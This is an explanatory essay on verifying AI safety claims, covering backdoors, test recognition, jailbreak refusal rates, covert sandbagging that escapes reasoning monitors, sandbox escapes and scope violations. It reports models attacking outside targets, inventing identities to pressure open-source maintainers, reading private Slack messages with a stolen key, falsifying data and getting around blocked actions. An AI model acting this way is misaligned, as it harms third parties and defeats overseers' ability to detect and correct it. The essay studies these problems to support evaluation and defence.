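The data-transfer program curl, which has more than 20 billion installations, gives a rough idea of how many flaws a scan can miss. Its developers already used several AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) what happened when someone scanned the program's 178,000 lines with Mythos for a report dated 6 May.

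The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also said the scan had found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. Stenberg expected there were more flaws to find.

The next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that these included memory-safety problems and a flaw that had been in the code for 25 years. AISLE, which has its own AI scanner, claims credit for six of the 18. According to Stenberg's blog, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), the following release fixed nine more, and the one planned for 14 October will fix another 22. One of those has a "high" severity rating, which the project had given only twice since 2021.

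That makes 49 vulnerabilities, of which the Mythos scan had reported one. If all of them were in the code it examined, its detection power for these flaws was about 2%. The true figure may be higher, because some flaws may be newer than the scan and developers may have fixed others just before it. Other inspectors, many of them using AI, found the remaining 48, which benefited curl's users. But the short list in May was a poor guide to how many flaws remained.

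### What a falling discovery rate can mean

A year earlier, curl had seemed to have few vulnerabilities left to find. Stenberg, posting as bagder in *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, counted 520 reports and 78 confirmed vulnerabilities. The latest had arrived 90 days before, and the queue was empty. The project later closed the bounty because of worthless AI-written reports. Stenberg (2026) recalls in *curl up 2026 summary* that good reports began to flood in around March 2026. According to daily.dev's summary of another of his posts, *High-Quality Chaos*, the number of reports doubled and 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. The old bounty's rate was 15%, so the extra reports were about as reliable as the earlier ones.

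Inspectors can go months without finding a flaw even when many remain. Suppose the same people search a program every month, with a 50% chance of finding each of 100 easy flaws in a given month but only a 0.1% chance of finding each of 100 hard ones. They find about 50 flaws in the first month. By the eleventh, they can expect to find only about one every seven months, although about 99 remain. A new tool with a 20% chance of finding each hard flaw would then find about 20 in its first month.

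The falling rate does suggest that the same people, searching in the same way, will find little next month. This gives some protection against attackers with similar methods, but none against an attacker with a better tool or the person who planted the flaw.

The rate can also fall because nobody is accepting reports. Curl's maintainers took a break from vulnerability reports in July 2026, and the official count for that month was zero.

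Stenberg has proposed a different measure, the age of newly found vulnerabilities. He argues in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) that if tools find nearly everything, only recent mistakes should be left, so this age should drop towards zero. In *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025), he put the median age of curl's vulnerabilities at about six years and the average at about eight. The 25-year-old flaw fixed in June 2026 suggests that curl was still far from zero on this measure. Even if the ages fell to zero, they would describe only the kinds of flaw that the tools can find.

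### Inspectors with the same blind spots or interests

Two inspectors can estimate what they have both missed by comparing their lists. If they search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the total number of flaws is about

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers each inspector found and $m$ is the number on both lists. Two inspectors who each find 20 flaws, 10 of them the same, would estimate a total of 40. But suppose the program has 100 flaws and neither inspector can recognise 60 of them. If each finds half of the other 40, their lists will typically look exactly like this, and they will still estimate 40.

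AI inspectors may well share blind spots of this kind. Stenberg observes that the AI tools he has seen find new instances of known kinds of error but have not yet reported a new kind of vulnerability. If a language model also wrote the code, the inspector may repeat the mistaken assumption that caused the flaw.

An inspector may also find a flaw and keep quiet about it. A bounty hunter might sell it to criminals for more than the bounty, and an inspector paid by the maker may not want to lose a customer. An AI inspector that shared the goals of the AI system it was checking would also have a reason to keep quiet. Testing such an inspector with planted flaws would not show that it reports every flaw it finds, since it could report all the planted ones and withhold an important real one.

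If an inspector reports a flaw and supplies the input that triggers it, the buyer can run that input and doesn't need to trust the inspector. One honest and capable inspector among ten is therefore enough to expose a flaw, even if the buyer doesn't know which one is honest. But a report of no flaws gives the buyer nothing to run, so if all ten report no flaws, the buyer still has to judge whether any of them could have found a flaw and would have reported it.

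## Which AI safety properties are claims that no bad case exists?

Much of what people want from a safe AI model has the same form as "this program has no backdoor". They want a model that never obeys a secret trigger, never helps anyone build a weapon and never breaks out of the computers its developer tests it on. Each of these is a universal claim, so one bad case refutes it. But some universal claims are much easier to check than others, and five questions explain most of the difference:

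1. How large is the domain? A lock with two buttons allows few short sequences, while a language model accepts more prompts than anyone could try.
2. Can testers reach all of it? Some cases arise only in real use, or only after the tests are over.
3. Would testers recognise a failure? A wrong sum is easy to spot, but biased advice may look like honest advice.
4. Does anyone influence where the failures lie? The maker of a backdoor does, and an AI model might too if it can tell when somebody is testing it.
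5. How many failures are tolerable? If the answer is "a few", the buyer really wants a low failure rate, and a sample can estimate that.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

The claim "no input triggers behaviour that somebody planted in the model" covers every input, including those that are not typed prompts. Companies connect language models to email, databases and websites through software called a harness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the trigger can then be the content of a web page, the name of a tool or something that builds up over several messages. Testing a model in a chat window therefore cannot certify it for use in a different harness. Scanners find many of the backdoors that researchers plant, but nobody knows how many of a real attacker's backdoors they would find.

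A model with a secret loyalty covertly favours some person or group, and most buyers would not tolerate even one case of this. Hughes and colleagues mention outside auditors who check models for such loyalties. Whoever planted the loyalty chose when it shows, and even then a single failure may be impossible to recognise, because a model that recommends a supplier owned by the person it favours may still be giving sound advice. The tester has to swap the names of two suppliers and run the model again to see whether it still recommends the same name. Catching the program that displayed its user's PIN also took two runs.

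### Hidden goals and models that recognise tests

"The model has no hidden goal" means that there is no situation in which the model will pursue an aim it conceals from its developers. The most important situations are those where it could do serious damage without being caught. Testers can simulate these, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave well during the test. It would then resemble Volkswagen's software, except that no engineer would have written the code that checks for a test.

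Models can often recognise tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 language models which were which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study each did better than the same company's older ones.

Some of this may reflect writing style. Every model asked rated records of real use by one of Anthropic's Claude models as more real, and the model that produced a record accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted. They also assumed that models answered honestly, but a model could hide this ability by giving wrong answers.

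Looking inside the model avoids that last problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the models contain this information, but not that they use it.

Some test results are already hard to interpret because models recognised that they were being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September 2026, describes tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning whether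 its aims match what its developers intend. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

However, a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. The same paper cites Knecht and co-authors (2026), who found that reasoning models act much the same when they say they are in a test. OpenAI also compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated coding tasks where neither model mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. So Astra's better results did not come only from tests it openly recognised, but it may have recognised others without saying so.

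Testers can also look for a hidden goal in the model's written reasoning, but this has become less reliable. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor with access only to the reasoning caught every successful attack. After OpenAI added a sentence saying that such a monitor was present, the monitor caught substantially fewer because Astra wrote less, although nobody had told it to avoid detection. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every attack, but it would be less useful if a model pursued a hidden goal through actions that look innocent.

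### Prompts that defeat a model's refusals

The claim "No prompt gets the model to give help it should refuse" covers every possible prompt and every longer conversation. Attackers choose their prompts, so a successful one is a problem however rarely it would come up in ordinary use. A failure is usually easy to recognise by reading the answer.

Without Astra's outer safeguards, the claim that no prompt can get forbidden help with hacking is false. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get such help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that block harmful requests in the released product. The claim is true of the whole product only if no prompt gets past both the model and the classifiers.

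A refusal rate can make a model seem much safer than it is when attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the model would withstand ten attempts only 41% of the time and fifty attempts about 1% of the time. OpenAI runs a test in which the model passes only if it withstands all $n$ attempts by an attacker who adapts to its answers. The larger $n$ is, the closer the test comes to the universal claim that no attack succeeds.

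How many failures are tolerable depends on how much a single answer helps an attacker. For biological weapons, OpenAI is less worried about a single response that gets past one layer of defence, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with many steps. If an attacker needs 20 answers and each request has a one-in-ten chance of getting through, the attacker would need about 200 requests on average, which might be enough to get noticed and banned. An attacker with a prompt that works every time would need only 20 requests, so reusable jailbreaks are much more dangerous than occasional failures.

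### Dangerous capabilities and "cannot rule out"

"The model cannot do X" ranges over every way of drawing the ability out, including better prompts, more tools, more time and further training. This domain needs a limit, since with enough training almost any model could learn X. Let $S(e)$ mean that method $e$ gets the model to do X, and let $B$ be the most that anyone with access to the model could spend. The claim is then

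$$\text{for every method } e \text{ that costs at most } B,\ \text{not } S(e).$$

The limit is higher for a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain than for one that outsiders can reach only through prompts.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. By OpenAI's definition, a model has these capabilities if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

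Taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies to every model, because no tester can try every method. Yet OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below Critical without proving that no method could elicit greater capabilities. In practice, the phrase meant Astra's results were strong enough to justify precautions before anyone had proof. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework also required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

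This standard is sensible because the developer can act without waiting for a demonstration. But somebody has to decide how strong a result must be to count, and an outsider cannot easily check that judgement.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Its experts had asked Astra to attack a browser and an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. In the browser test, Astra produced a working attack after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. If OpenAI had stopped after a day, that test would have found no working attack.

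Those attacks prove that Astra can break into at least some well-protected software. They don't prove that it can break into "many" systems, as one of the two definitions requires, so the rating still involved judgement. Irregular, an outside security company, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These tests alone could have suggested that Astra lacked a capability that OpenAI's own tests found. OpenAI accordingly describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

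Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. On a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the expert level of 80%, but it declined to answer many of them. OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%. This is a cautious way to score a model that openly refuses, but it doesn't help with one that gives wrong answers on purpose.

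### Capabilities that a model hides

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it failed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming test, the monitor caught none. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they are not evidence that it has ever sandbagged on its own initiative.

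Further training can often draw out a hidden capability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes training on correct examples as a strong method that needs only a few of them. But testers must already have those correct answers, which they can supply for school mathematics but may not have for a skill that no human has yet.

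*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports similar success by working on a model's activations. It covers five kinds of sandbagging model, including models that answer correctly only after a password and one that learned to underperform when it saw signs of an evaluation. The method reached its limit on a model with an extra layer of protection. It also started from about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged responses, and a tester who doesn't know whether a model is hiding anything wouldn't know how to obtain the honest responses.

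*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals. The study used only ten models and one team of testers, so it could not estimate how often such a search succeeds. These experiments show that any serious test for a dangerous capability should include further training, but they don't establish how likely such a test is to detect a hidden capability in a model that nobody has deliberately locked.

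### Knowledge that should be gone

A developer may try to remove knowledge from a finished model, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. The claim that no trace of this knowledge remains means that no question or method of retraining, within some limit on resources, would recover it. A wrong answer doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a model can give the same wrong answer when the knowledge is only suppressed.

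Very low scores can even be a sign of knowledge. On 100 questions with four possible answers each, random guessing would get about 25 right. It would get five or fewer right less than once in a million tries. A model that scores that low can probably identify the right answers and is avoiding them.

A better test compares the treated model with one that never had the knowledge. Suppose both receive the same training examples, and the treated model regains the knowledge after 50 while the other needs 5,000. The treated model must have kept something that helped. If both need 5,000, this test has found no trace of the knowledge, but another might. The comparison is also expensive because it requires training a second model without the knowledge.

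Whether a trace of a fact remains depends on whether facts the model can infer count. A model that no longer remembers that Paris is the capital of France may work it out from knowing that the French president lives there. The developer has then removed the fact, but a user can still get it. If the developer trains the model to fail the questions on a known test, the model may also still reveal the knowledge when asked other questions. How much remaining knowledge is tolerable depends on how dangerous it is.

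### Ways out of a test environment

Developers test powerful models in closed environments called sandboxes, which are meant to keep the model away from other computers. To claim that a sandbox has no way out is to claim that no sequence of actions by the model has an unauthorised effect outside it. This depends mainly on the environment, so the developer can restrict the environment to leave fewer cases to check. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that a model on a local computer with no network connection cannot contact anyone by itself, even if it has malicious intent. But many useful tests need software updates or websites, and each connection adds more cases to check.

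In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated also played a key role. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. Axios also mentions other models that had worked outside their test environments.

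OpenAI later tested Astra on 22 pieces of software similar to those in the outer parts of its own systems. Astra broke through 10 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol had broken through only one. The software was the same for both models, so GPT-5.6 Sol had missed most of the holes. A developer that relies on an old model's failure to escape may therefore be wrong about whether the next model can. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these components, because further layers of protection surround them.

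If a model's escape could harm outsiders, containment has to prevent every escape. An escape is easy to recognise if somebody watches every exit, but the most important exits may be ones nobody knew about. The model also influences which cases arise, because it can search for a weak point rather than find one by chance.

### Actions outside the authorised scope

A model can also do something forbidden without escaping. "The model never acts outside its authorised scope" is a claim about every task, every set of instructions and every action the model can take. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI placed decoy targets next to the hardest ExploitGym problems to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its own problem. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, while Astra made none. OpenAI warns that this result "does not establish"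 that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

Another test in the same report shows that the warning was justified. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra simulated hacking problems in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to win the developers' trust. More explicit instructions reduced this to 2 of 500 runs. If the 500 runs are independent, the true rate could still be as high as 1.3% at 95% confidence.

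Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly concluded that it was. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, these runs are much weaker evidence about how it would behave in real use. But AISI notes that in earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their scope. AISI has also reported a case outside OpenAI. According to a news report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Anthropic's Mythos model created fake identities to pressure people into approving malicious code in an open-source project.

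Testers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages, which the user had neither allowed nor forbidden. OpenAI's monitor flagged this as serious, but some engineers might call it initiative. Most employers would forgive a few minor oversteps, but not an attack on another company.

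The table summarises how the five questions apply to each property.

| Property | Domain | Can testers reach all of it? | Would they recognise a failure? | Who influences where failures lie? | Tolerable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor or secret loyalty | Every input, in every harness | No | Often for a backdoor; for a loyalty, perhaps only by comparing runs | Whoever planted it | None |
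| No hidden goal | Every situation, including real chances to do damage | No, only imitations | Not if the model conceals it well | Possibly the model | None, if the model could do serious harm |
| No prompt that defeats the refusals | Every prompt and conversation | No | Usually | The attacker | Depends on the harm one answer can do |
| No dangerous capability | Every way of drawing it out, including further training, up to a cost limit | No | Yes if the model succeeds, but a low score may be deliberate | Possibly the model | None |
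| No trace of removed knowledge | Every question and every retraining, up to a cost limit | No | Only by comparison with a model that never had it | The developer, through its choice of removal method | Depends on the knowledge |
| No way out of a test environment | Every sequence of actions the model can take | Sometimes, if the environment is very simple | Yes, if somebody watches every exit | The environment's designers, and the model if it searches for exits | None, if outsiders could be harmed |
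| No action outside authorised scope | Every task, instruction and action | No | Often, but people disagree about unclear cases | Users who give unclear instructions, and possibly the model | A few minor ones |

### Safety claims of other forms

Some safety claims are existence claims, which are easier to settle. One success was enough to show that Astra can break into a well-protected browser. But the success has to demonstrate the claimed ability. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, and OpenAI suspects that it remembered some of them. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended.

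Claims about rates need a sample that resembles real use. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks based on its own employees' work. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of them (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about similar work at OpenAI but, as OpenAI acknowledges, much weaker evidence about other users.

Sample size also matters. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

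Other claims mix the two forms. "Whenever an authorised person tells the model to stop, it stops within ten seconds" means that for every command there is a moment within ten seconds when the model has stopped. One run that takes eleven seconds refutes it. If the claim had no time limit, no test could refute it either, because a model still running after an hour might stop a minute later. The claim must also define "stop". In one simulation, Astra set up an hourly helper at a user's request, and stopping Astra would not necessarily stop the helper.

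A few important properties have no agreed specification. OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of its measurements support this. But Astra received more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials, and its written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour. Whether it is better aligned overall depends on how much weight each measurement should have. One unauthorised search would refute "Astra never searches for credentials without permission", but nobody can say what single example would refute "Astra is aligned".

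### Where the comparison with software backdoors fails

The theorems about backdoors assume a failure so rare that testers almost never see it, but many failures of AI models are common. In a test that OpenAI built after Astra's training, Astra tried to get around a warning or a blocked action in 19% of runs. Ordinary testing works well for failures this frequent. Testers can find them without a secret key, and the developer can measure whether a change in training has reduced them.

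Most of these failures are unplanned, so nobody has hidden them from testers. They often have recognisable causes, such as unclear instructions or a task that is too difficult, and one failure suggests where to look for others. AISI, for example, based its test on attacks that other models had carried out on real open-source projects. However, an attacker who designs a trigger can make sure that finding one backdoor doesn't help testers find the next.

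Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so one clean run on a prompt doesn't show that the prompt is safe. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model fails on input $x$. This is rarely exactly zero, because a model usually gives even very unlikely words some chance. A realistic universal claim therefore needs a limit $\tau$:

$$\text{for every } x \text{ in } D,\quad p(x) \le \tau.$$

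If $\tau$ is one in a million, then by the rule of three a tester needs 3 million clean runs of each prompt.

An attacker can hide a backdoor behind a cryptographic trigger that tests will almost never set off by chance, but a model that has to infer from the style of a conversation whether it is being tested will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it classifies a situation as real, and it misclassifies 1% of tests as real use. A thousand tests would then catch it about ten times. But if it misbehaves in only one in a thousand of the situations it classifies as real, the same thousand tests would have only about a 1% chance of catching it.

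## What can be claimed when absence cannot be shown?

A maker who cannot prove that a product has no hidden flaw can often prove a narrower claim that is still useful to the buyer. Sometimes this means changing the product so that there is less to check.

### Accepting fewer inputs

Many websites let visitors use bold type and links in comments but don't accept HTML, the language of web pages. HTML can contain programs, and it is hard to tell whether a given piece of it is harmless. So the sites offer a small markup language with symbols for little more than bold type and links, and translate it into HTML. They then only have to make sure that their own translator produces nothing dangerous, rather than judge HTML written by strangers.

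The bank could restrict its form in the same way, by dropping names and addresses and accepting incomes and loan amounts only in whole thousands of dollars, up to a million. Applicants could then no longer request an exact amount such as $20,013.57. With 80 possible ages, that leaves 80 million possible forms, which a computer could run through the classifier in 80 seconds at a million a second. A clerk could not judge 80 million decisions, but a program could check them against simple rules, for example that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. A clean result would prove that the classifier never breaks these rules, as long as its answer depends only on the form. It would not prove that every approved applicant deserved a loan. A classifier that Snoogle had made to favour everyone aged 43 could still pass.

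The bank gives up information in exchange, so its classifier may make more mistakes. A language model that accepted only 80 million prompts would be of little use.

Restricting the designer's choices can help too, because a public procedure for generating constants leaves little room for a hidden key like the one suspected in Dual EC. For example, the hash function SHA-256 takes its starting values from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers. A dishonest designer might still be able to choose among 1,000 equally natural procedures, but that choice would probably help only if at least about one constant in a thousand had an exploitable weakness.

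Developers can restrict what an AI model can reach during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training with no live internet access, behind network barriers that cut off the whole computing cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get out. If the barriers hold, a model with a hidden goal cannot use the internet to pursue it during training, but this protection weakens once customers give the model access to their own systems.

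### Certifying the area around one input

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to prove that no small change to a particular input will alter the answer. Instead of running the classifier once, the user runs it on many copies of the input with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the classifier gives the leading answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the most common answer stays the same for every change smaller than

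$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here a fraction $p$ of a bell curve lies below the point $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations above its average. With only two possible answers, the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Suppose the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of $100 to the loan amount, and the classifier refuses 99% of the noisy copies of an application for $20,000. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, changing the amount by less than $233 cannot turn the refusal into an approval. The worst possible classifier refuses everything below $20,233 and approves everything above it. Even with that classifier, an applicant would have to ask for $20,233 before half the noisy copies were approved. Cohen and co-authors proved that no other classifier with the same 99% refusal rate lets a smaller change reverse the answer.

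The bank has to estimate the 99% figure from samples, which limits the radius it can claim. If the classifier refuses all of 100,000 noisy copies, the bank can claim a radius of about 3.8 standard deviations with 99.9% confidence. A million copies would raise the radius only to about 4.3.

A maker who knows about the noise can design a backdoor to get around it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) point out that the defence works only if the user knows how large the backdoor's changes can be. Snoogle could tell its customers to change the amount by $500, and adding enough noise to cover a change that large might spoil the classifier's ordinary decisions. Snoogle could also make the classifier approve one favoured customer for every amount near $20,000. The bank would then get a valid certificate for the wrong answer, because the certificate shows only that small changes to the amount don't change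 the answer.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and co-authors certified correct answers for 49% of test images against changes of total size up to 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a typical image, alters each pixel by about a third of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. In 2022 Carlini and co-authors raised the share to 71% by cleaning the noisy copies with an image generator before classifying them.

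For language models, Kumar and co-authors (2023) proposed deleting up to $d$ tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and running a safety filter on every shortened version. If the filter recognises a harmful request, adding up to $d$ tokens to the end cannot hide it. But this guarantee doesn't cover attackers who reword the request.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor that a buyer cannot detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

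Their method builds on an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program should add and subtract numbers and keep the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 20 and 35, the user picks a random number, say 71. The program computes 20 + 71, which is 91, and 35 − 71, which is −36, or 64 after adding 100. It then adds 91 and 64 and keeps the last two digits, 55. All three steps are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with other random numbers, the most common answer is therefore almost certainly right, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

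A similar trick works for a model whose correct output is a linear function of its inputs. Suppose the correct output at some point is 2, but an attacker has changed it to 100. The user draws a random line through that point and runs the model on two other points on the line, 4 and 7 units away. If the outputs are 14 and 23, the output rises by 3 per unit, so the correct output at the original point should be $14 - 4 \times 3 = 2$. The user repeats this with other lines and takes the median. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to choose the two points so that each, taken alone, is a random ordinary input. Since the model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, the attacker cannot have corrupted many of these points.

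The paper covers three classes of function:

- **Linear functions.** The number of questions does not grow with the number of inputs $n$, and the user needs no correct answers to compare with. But small errors in the model's answers can grow in proportion to $n$.
- **Polynomials of degree $d$.** The user asks about $d+1$ points on each line, and errors can grow by a factor of the order of $(nd^2)^d$. With ten inputs and degree 2, this is about 1,600.
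- **"Fourier-heavy" functions of yes-or-no inputs.** These are functions in which every pattern that matters has a strong effect, and they include shallow decision trees. The user finds the patterns by questioning the suspect model and then measures their effects on fresh data. An accurate model cannot hide such a strong pattern, so the attacker has no influence on the result.

The user needs to know only that the model is accurate on average, which a sample can show. The security guarantee assumes that the correct answers are close to a function of one of these kinds, on a known distribution of inputs. It holds even when the attacker chooses the input, as Snoogle's customers do, a case the theorems about random triggers did not cover. But nobody has shown that good lending decisions, let alone good answers from a language model, are this simple. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results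 preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models.

A buyer could also train the delivered model a little further and hope that this breaks any backdoor. The 2022 paper shows that a maker can build a signature-based backdoor that survives this kind of training.

### Checking how the model was trained

If the bank chooses the training method and the data, it can ask Snoogle for a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran that method correctly. Checking the proof takes much less computing than training the model again. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues list this among the possible defences, but add that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because their white-box backdoors are planted by tampering only with those numbers. The bank would therefore have to supply the numbers itself, get a proof that Snoogle drew them fairly, or have several servers,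 at least one of them honest, generate them together.

Snoogle would have to do considerably more work than ordinary training requires. The proof also helps only a bank that wants to rent computing power. If the bank is paying for expertise, Snoogle chooses the training method, and a proof that it followed its own method gives the bank little assurance. The proof doesn't rule out flaws that come from honest training either, such as a misleading shortcut in the data or a hidden goal that nobody intended.

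### Estimating failures that no test has shown

If all $m$ tests pass, we can bound the failure rate at about $3/m$. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tries to estimate much lower rates without running more tests.

One approach is importance sampling, in which the tester makes failures more common and then corrects for it. Suppose a harmful pattern appears in one application in ten million. The tester draws 10,000 applications from a distribution in which the pattern appears once in a hundred, and sees about 100 failures. The pattern is 100,000 times more common in this distribution, so the tester divides the 1% failure rate by 100,000 to estimate the real rate of one in ten million.

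The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal scores. A language model gives every possible next token a score and usually outputs the one with the highest score. Suppose a bad token's score minus the highest score of any other token averages −10, with a standard deviation of 2. If this difference follows a bell curve, the bad token will score highest about three times in ten million, even if it has never done so in a test.

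Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and extrapolation on small language models, using rare outputs whose true probabilities they had measured by brute force. Both methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause a failure or come close to causing one, so it doesn't work against a cryptographic trigger. Extrapolation doesn't need a failing input, but it assumes that all inputs follow the same bell curve, and a planted exception may not follow it.

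In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and co-authors (2025) estimate how bad the worst prompt will be when a model receives far more prompts than its testers tried. For each test prompt, they measure the probability $p$ of a bad answer, which they can often calculate from the model's token probabilities even when $p$ is tiny. They then examine how the largest $p$ grows with the number of prompts.

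In the method of Jones and co-authors, $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt, where $p$ is its probability of producing a bad answer, shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose it is 20 for the worst of 1,000 prompts and 14 for the worst of 10,000, a factor of 0.7. For the worst of a million prompts, it should then be about $14 \times 0.7^2 \approx 6.9$. That prompt would produce a bad answer about once in a thousand tries, although the worst of the 10,000 tested prompts did so less than once in a million. Jones and co-authors report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they tested.

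These forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They work well for a company that expects a billion ordinary users, but they put no limit on the risk from someone who types a secret trigger.

### Listing everything a network represents

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and co-authors, 2022) describes a way to make universal claims about a network without testing every input. Elhage and co-authors hoped to identify every feature in the network, meaning every pattern of activity that stands for something, such as "this text is in French". With a complete list, a researcher could check a claim against every feature instead of every prompt. The paper presents this as a significant step towards showing that a network lacks the mechanisms for deliberate deception, for example.

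A network can represent more features than it has neurons, which the paper calls superposition. For example, two neurons can represent five features as directions in a plane, pointing from the center of a pentagon to its corners, if few of the features are active at once. Each neuron then helps represent several features, so nobody can identify the features by examining one neuron at a time.

Researchers have since trained other networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the features. In 2024 a team at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from one of the company's Claude models. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them, so the list was clearly incomplete. In 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave this research lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks.

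A longer list of features might still miss a backdoor. A sparse autoencoder learns features from the network's activity on sample text, so it cannot learn one that becomes active only when a trigger appears if the sample doesn't contain that trigger. And if the harm comes from a combination of ordinary features, a list of 34 million leaves almost 600 trillion pairs to check.

### Combining evidence in a safety case

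Because no single method is enough, some developers want to combine several in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Researchers at Anthropic think a mathematical guarantee that a system is safe in the real world is probably infeasible. Ideally, they would like a safety case to conclude with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

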